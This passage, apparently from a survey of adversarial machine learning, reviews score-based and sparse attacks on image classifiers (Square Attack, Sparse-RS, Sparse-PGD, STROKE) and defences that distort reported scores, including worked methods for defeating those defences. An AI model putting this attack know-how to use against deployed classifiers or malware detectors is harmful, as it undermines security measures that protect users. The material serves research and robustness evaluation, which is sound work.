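Square Attack was the best, or tied for best, of AutoAttack's four components on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. On one model, it reduced robust accuracy to 90.86%, compared with 94.16% for the best gradient attack.

Square Attack was clearly weaker on CIFAR-10. For the 25 models tested at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 6 to 71 percentage points higher under Square Attack than under targeted APGD. Square Attack did best on only one of the 28 CIFAR-10 models with l∞ defences, the one by Xiao and colleagues. Its result alone can greatly overestimate robustness, so an evaluator with access to the weights should use it as a check on the gradient attacks.

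Random search also works less well when the model is random, because a lower margin may be due to luck. For such models, Croce and Hein accepted a change only if it lowered the average loss over 20 passes through the network, and they cut the search to 1,000 steps to save time. On one randomised CIFAR-10 model, this left 78.61% robust accuracy, compared with 48.81% for APGD with cross-entropy.

### Later versions and rivals

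Hein and two co-authors replaced the fixed schedule with a learned one in Meta Square Attack (2021). A small trained controller sets the size of each square based on how often recent proposals succeeded, and a second controller sets the colours. After 500 queries, robust accuracy on 16 CIFAR-10 models was about 4 to 7 points lower than with the original schedule, but after 5,000 queries the advantage was at most one point.

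Also in 2021, Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to the l1-norm and included it, along with an l1 version of APGD, in a version of AutoAttack for that norm.

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) let an untargeted attack run briefly and then fixed the leading wrong class as its target. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 85.0% to 98.0% with the cross-entropy loss. With the default margin loss, the rate stayed at 98.7% because that loss already follows the strongest wrong class at every step.

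Square Attack is still the usual test for new defences against score-based attacks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, used only Square Attack because it was the strongest score-based attack in the benchmark BlackboxBench (2025). In their preliminary tests, Bandits and SignHunter were too weak to give meaningful results.

### Defences that alter the scores

Square Attack accepts or rejects each proposal by comparing two margins, so a defender can mislead it by changing the reported scores without changing the predicted class.

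*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all logits by a new random factor at every query. Suppose the best margin recorded so far is 3. If a better image with a true margin of 2 gets a factor of 5, the attack rejects it because the reported margin is 10. If a worse image with a true margin of 4 gets a factor of 0.5, the attack accepts it because the reported margin is 2. Later proposals then need a reported margin below 2, which is unlikely because most factors are much larger than 0.5.

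With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, a limit of 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43.05% on a CIFAR-10 network and to 48.52% on an ImageNet network. Each figure comes from 1,000 images. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the attack succeeded 53.0% of the time against the same defence, so the smaller sample probably overstates the protection.

An attacker can query each proposal several times and average the results. With ten queries per proposal and 1,000 steps, averaging raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 36.34% to 42.53%. But Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits, so the attacker could avoid averaging by using the DLR loss in the acceptance test, since that loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits. The published adaptive tests don't include this attack.

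Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, distorts the margin without randomness, so that over parts of its range the reported margin rises when the true margin falls. Two papers from 2026 broke it by reversing the acceptance rule whenever the search stalls. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.80% to 81.42% this way.

Dashed Line Defense should resist such reversals. It divides the margin into intervals of length 6 and each interval into narrow strips, which alternate between two formulas. For a true margin L between 0 and 6, the reported margin is either 1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L. A true margin of 4 falls in a strip with the second formula and is reported as 0.6. If the attack lowers the true margin to 2, which falls in a strip with the first formula, the reported margin rises to 3.2 and the attack rejects the change.

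Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The standard attack reduced a WideResNet's accuracy to 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it. Their most successful adaptive attack, which sometimes accepts a worse image, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the adaptive attack is poor even against the undefended network, whose accuracy it reduced only to 58.1%.

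A better attack seems easy to build, because an attacker who knows the settings can undo the distortion. Between 0 and 6, the first formula gives only values above 1.8 and the second only values below it. A reported 3.2 must therefore come from an original value of (3.2 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 2, and a reported 0.6 from (1.8 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 4. The same calculation works in every interval. None of the attacks that Fu and colleagues tested undoes the distortion this way.

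Javeri and colleagues change the probabilities a model reports so that the gradient they imply points away from the true one. They prove that, for very small random steps, the share of steps wrongly accepted or rejected is at least the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees. An angle of 50 degrees, which was common in their ImageNet test, gives a share of at least 28%. Square Attack takes large steps, so the theorem is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

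In their experiments, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate at ε = 0.05 from 99.38% to 30.71% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 97.90% to 33.83% on an ImageNet transformer. The attack had only 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of the usual limit. The two adaptive attacks on the transformer succeeded at most 30.12% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who designs a method for it. The defence also adds about 15% to the model's inference time.

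Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and the defence by Javeri and colleagues all leave the predicted class unchanged, so every adversarial example for the original network still works. An attacker can search for one using only the predicted labels, although Dashtbani and colleagues note that this usually takes thousands of queries instead of dozens. An attacker with the weights can bypass the altered scores. The defences also give honest users less reliable confidence scores. With factors of up to 1,000, Random Logit Scaling raised the average gap between a CIFAR-10 network's confidence and its accuracy from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

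## Sparse-RS and attacks on a few pixels, a patch or a frame

A sparse attack changes only a few elements of an input, but may change each by any amount. The changes to a photograph are visible, for example as scattered bright dots or a small sticker, but a person still recognises the subject. The threat model either limits the number of changed elements (the l0-norm) to k or restricts the changes to a small region, such as a patch or the image border.

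In a colour image, each pixel has three colour values, and k can count either pixels or values. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. A limit of 50 pixels lets the attacker change up to 150 values, while a limit of 50 colour values allows only 50, so results under the two limits are not comparable.

### Why gradients help less

There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 50,176. A gradient predicts the effect of changing many values slightly, but here the attacker must change only a few pixels by large amounts. The set of allowed inputs is also not convex. If two perturbations change 50 pixels each and have none in common, their average changes 100 pixels and breaks the limit.

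PGD₀, which Croce and Hein adapted from PGD in 2019, takes a gradient step, keeps the k largest pixel changes and resets all other pixels. The change to a new pixel must therefore become larger than one of the current k changes in a single step, or it is reset. *Sparse-PGD* describes PGD₀ as very likely to get stuck in local maxima for this reason.

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch, also from 2019, needs only the model's scores. It changes one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours (every channel at 0 or 1). According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, CornerSearch then ranks these changes by their effect on the scores. It then tries combinations of the highest-ranked changes. On ImageNet, the ranking alone takes 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 queries.

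### Searching over positions and values

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, use random search instead, which works with any constraint as long as the attacker can generate allowed inputs. They describe a perturbation by the set of changed positions, M, and the new values at those positions, Δ. Each step works as follows:

1. Change M at random to get a new set M′.
2. Change Δ at random to get new values Δ′.
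3. Write the values Δ′ into the original image at the positions M′.
4. Query the model, and keep M′ and Δ′ only if the loss is lower than the best so far.

Sparse-RS builds every candidate from the original image, so a position that leaves M returns to its original value and every candidate stays within the limit. It uses the same loss functions as Square Attack. The versions for pixels, patches and frames differ in how they propose M′ and Δ′.

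The pixel version starts with k random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour. At each step it resets a share of these pixels, gives random extreme colours to the same number of new ones and leaves the rest unchanged. In an untargeted ImageNet attack with 10,000 queries, the share is 15% at first, 7.5% from query 50 and 1.5% from query 8,000. With k = 50, the attack swaps seven or eight pixels per step at first and one pixel per step from query 4,000.

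In tests that kept the share constant, small shares still gave a high success rate but needed more queries, and the largest shares lowered the success rate. The same algorithm can attack colour values instead of pixels by treating the image as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels.

### How many queries the search needs

Croce and colleagues analysed the search on a simplified problem, a linear two-class model whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Flipping an input changes the margin by a fixed amount, its weight, so the best attack flips the k inputs with the lowest weights. Measuring every weight takes about one query per input, or 150,528 queries for an input the size of an ImageNet picture.

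Suppose the attacker is satisfied with any k positions among the m smallest weights, and the search swaps one position per query. If i of its positions already qualify, a swap adds another only if it removes one of the k − i that don't qualify and picks one of the m − i suitable ones outside the set. The probability is

(k − i)/k · (m − i)/(d − k)

where d is the number of inputs. The search accepts a swap only if the new weight is smaller, so the number of qualifying positions never falls. Starting from none, the expected number of queries is the sum of the reciprocals:

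E = (d − k) · k · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)) < (d − k) · k · (ln k + 2)/(m − k)

with i running from 0 to k − 1. For d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 10,000, the bound is about 4,500 queries, and the exact sum is about 3,400. The first suitable position takes about 15 queries and the last about 760.

Finding exactly the 50 smallest weights (m = 50) would take about 12 million queries, roughly 80 times as many as measuring every weight. The last swap alone would take 7.5 million on average. Random search is therefore efficient only if the attacker can accept a good set of pixels instead of the best one. The analysis is only a rough guide for neural networks, because sparse attacks make large changes and networks are approximately linear only close to the original image.

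### Results with a few pixels

Croce and colleagues tested the pixel version on two normally trained ImageNet networks, letting it change at most 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. The table gives the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, so a higher number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | black-box, 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |
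| PGD₀ | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | black-box, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | black-box, 10,000 queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |

CornerSearch was so slow that its results come from 100 images instead of 500. Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries on VGG-16 and 150 on ResNet-50.

Sparse-RS had a smaller lead over white-box attacks when the limit was on colour values rather than whole pixels. With 50 colour values, Sparse-RS succeeded on 92.8% and 88.8% of images, and the best white-box attack, PDPGD, on 89.6% and 87.2%. In targeted attacks with 150 colour values, PDPGD succeeded on 92.8% and 94.2%, and Sparse-RS on 90.8% and 80.0%. In targeted attacks with 150 whole pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% and 95.6%, and PGD₀ on 62.8% and 67.8%.

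Sparse-RS is also useful when gradients take too much computation. ABS and Binary ABS, two classifiers of MNIST digits, run 50 steps of gradient descent for every prediction and repeat this 1,000 times. By changing 12 pixels, Sparse-RS raised their robust error to 55% and 51%, while earlier attacks had reached at most 31% and 28%. The test used only 100 digits, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

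Sparse-RS also works on data other than images. Croce and colleagues attacked a malware detector that describes each Android app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker could only add features, so that the app would still work. All values in Δ were therefore 1, and the search changed only M. With limits of 80 and 160 added features, Sparse-RS succeeded more often at low query counts than two attacks that estimate gradients.

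### Patches

An adversarial patch may contain any colours but must stay in one small square. Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS for this threat model, searches for both the patch's position and its content. It makes four changes to the content before each change to the position in untargeted attacks, and nine in targeted attacks.

A position change shifts the patch by a random distance in each direction. The largest allowed shift starts at three quarters of the image's width and shrinks steadily to zero. The patch's content starts as 1,000 overlapping squares of random size and extreme colour. Patch-RS then adapts the updates of Square Attack, painting a random square within the patch in one extreme colour. In a patch 20 pixels wide, these squares start about 13 pixels wide and shrink to one pixel. At the end, the attack changes single colour channels.

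The untargeted attacks used patches of 20×20 pixels, which cover 0.8% of an ImageNet image, and had a limit of 10,000 queries. The targeted attacks used patches of 40×40 pixels, which cover 3.2%, and had a limit of 50,000. The white-box attack in the comparison, LOAP, updates the patch's content with PGD and moves the patch whenever a shift improves the loss.

| Patch | Network | Patch-RS | LOAP with estimated gradients | White-box LOAP |
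|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20, untargeted | VGG-16 | 87.8% | 55.1% | 98.3% |
| 20×20, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 40.6% | 82.2% |
| 40×40, targeted | VGG-16 | 72.7% | 23.9% | 99.4% |
| 40×40, targeted | ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 18.4% | 94.8% |

White-box access was thus a clear advantage here, unlike in the untargeted pixel tests. This is probably because the attacker no longer has to choose individual pixels. Once the patch's position is fixed, each value inside it can be anything between 0 and 1, and PGD handles such limits well.

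Most of the improvement over earlier black-box attacks came from the general scheme. When Croce and colleagues used unmodified Square Attack for the patch content, untargeted patches still succeeded on 85.6% of images against VGG-16 and 78.5% against ResNet-50.

### Frames and universal patches

An adversarial frame changes only the border of the image, so M is fixed and the search changes only Δ. A frame two pixels wide on a 224×224 image contains 224² − 220² = 1,776 pixels. Large squares do not fit inside the frame, so this version places a square with one corner on a random frame pixel and colours only the part that overlaps the frame.

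Untargeted frames two pixels wide fooled VGG-16 on 90.2% of images and ResNet-50 on 94.0%, compared with 77.8% and 80.7% when the squares had to fit inside the frame. Targeted frames three pixels wide succeeded on 65.7% of images for VGG-16 and 88.0% for ResNet-50. A white-box PGD attack succeeded on every image in all these tests.

A universal patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen, wherever it is placed. Croce and colleagues put one 50×50 patch at random positions on 30 training images and changed its content to lower the summed loss for the target class. Every 10,000 steps they drew new images and positions, so that the patch would not depend on a particular batch. They allowed 100,000 steps, each of which evaluates the model on all 30 images, for a total of 3 million queries if each image counts as one query.

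Averaged over ten target classes, Patch-RS patches succeeded against VGG-16 in 70.8% of cases, and patches made with Square Attack's updates succeeded in 72.9%. The best earlier method tested, ZO-AdaMM, which estimates gradients, reached 45.8%. Patches computed on a ResNet-50 and transferred to VGG-16 succeeded at most 3.3% of the time.

On ResNet-50, Patch-RS had an average success rate of only 30.4%, and the rate varied widely by target class. It was 92.5% for "digital clock" and 0% for "colobus", a monkey.

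### Sparse-PGD and the combined test

With *Sparse-PGD*, Xuyang Zhong and Chen Liu made it easier to choose pixels using gradients. Their white-box attack gives every pixel a continuous score and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. Gradient steps update both the scores and the colours. A pixel outside the current k keeps its score from step to step, so it can enter the set over several steps, which PGD₀ does not allow. If the chosen set stays the same for three steps without success, the attack restarts with random scores.

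On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD₀ without restarts reduced robust accuracy to 49.4% when it could change at most 20 pixels. Using separate scores and colours with gradient updates lowered this to 33.9%, and adding random restarts of the scores lowered it to 18.1%.

Zhong and Liu also built Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS and runs each for up to 10,000 iterations. They reran Sparse-RS with settings that made it stronger than the original. The table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks, using the better version of Sparse-PGD in each case.

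| Adversarial training | Sparse-RS, 10 pixels | Sparse-PGD, 10 pixels | Sparse-RS, 20 pixels | Sparse-PGD, 20 pixels | Ensemble, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ (PORT) | 27.5% | 31.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| l2 (PORT) | 37.7% | 33.0% | 10.5% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| l1 (l1-APGD) | 51.1% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| l0 (sTRADES) | 71.6% | 84.5% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD is stronger against the l2 and l1 networks at both limits. Sparse-RS is slightly stronger against the l∞ network, but its lead shrinks as the limit grows, and Sparse-PGD eventually overtakes it. The l0 networks were trained on Sparse-PGD's adversarial examples and mask their gradients. Using Sparse-PGD alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by 20 percentage points at a limit of 20 pixels.

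Zhong and Liu write that Sparse-PGD wins in all cases as the pixel limit grows, but in their results for the l0 networks, Sparse-RS's lead increased from 12.9 points at 10 pixels to 19.9 at 20.

Random search has more trouble when images are large and the attack may change many pixels. On an undefended classifier of 224 by 224 pixel traffic sign images, with a limit of 600 changed pixels, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 18.0% and Sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.3%. Sparse-PGD is also far stronger than Sparse-RS when both run for fewer than about 1,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu could therefore use Sparse-PGD for adversarial training with 20 iterations per batch, which is too few for Sparse-RS.

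Gradients made patch attacks stronger even against adversarially trained networks. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against 5×5 patches kept 72.9% robust accuracy under Sparse-RS but 56.0% under the gradient-based Sparse-PGD.

An attacker without the weights could run Sparse-PGD on a substitute model, but this works poorly. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) changed 10% of the pixels by small amounts. The better version of Sparse-PGD fooled the ResNet-50 it attacked on 99.95% of images, but the same altered images fooled five other convolutional networks an average of 20.27% of the time.

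### Newer black-box attacks

BruSLeAttack, which Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe presented in 2024, also uses only scores and limits how many pixels it changes. According to Song and Jung, it takes the replacement pixels from a synthetic image and selects them by Bayesian search. This image supplies the colours, so the attack only has to search for positions. It can use earlier queries to judge which positions are promising, whereas Sparse-RS draws new positions uniformly at random. Dashtbani and colleagues describe BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

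Two recent attacks compete with Patch-RS by allowing other shapes. One of them, *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), optimises the shape, location, number and content of patches together. It also merges nearby regions into connected, irregular patches so that they can be used on physical objects.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin rotated rectangles, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide. The attack tries 25 random strokes and adds the best one. Once the strokes cover the permitted area, it replaces existing strokes whenever a new one lowers the model's confidence in the correct class.

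Gupta and colleagues reran all three attacks on a ResNet-50 with the same images, hardware and method of counting queries. The nominal limit on changed pixels was 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

But the limit was not the same for all three attacks. Patch-RS must stay within 2% on every image, while STROKE stops adding strokes when the average over the batch reaches 2%. An image that fools the classifier early keeps its few strokes but still counts in STROKE's average, so harder images can go well over 2%. This probably inflates STROKE's success rate.

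For other networks and for targeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues copied the figures for IMPACT and Patch-RS from the IMPACT paper, which makes these comparisons less reliable. At the 2% limit on a vision transformer, the copied average for Patch-RS is 1,524 queries, but it needed 2,915 when Gupta and colleagues ran it themselves. STROKE does not always do best in the copied comparison either. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 43.0% of images, compared with 57.8% for IMPACT and 20.0% for Patch-RS.

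STROKE's advantage over Patch-RS may come largely from spreading its changes across the image. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, the pixel version of Sparse-RS fooled a ResNet-50 on every image by changing 150 scattered pixels (0.3% of the image), using an average of 359 queries. The comparison is rough because the images and network weights may differ from those in the STROKE tests, but Sparse-RS used less than a sixth of STROKE's nominal area and fewer than half as many queries.
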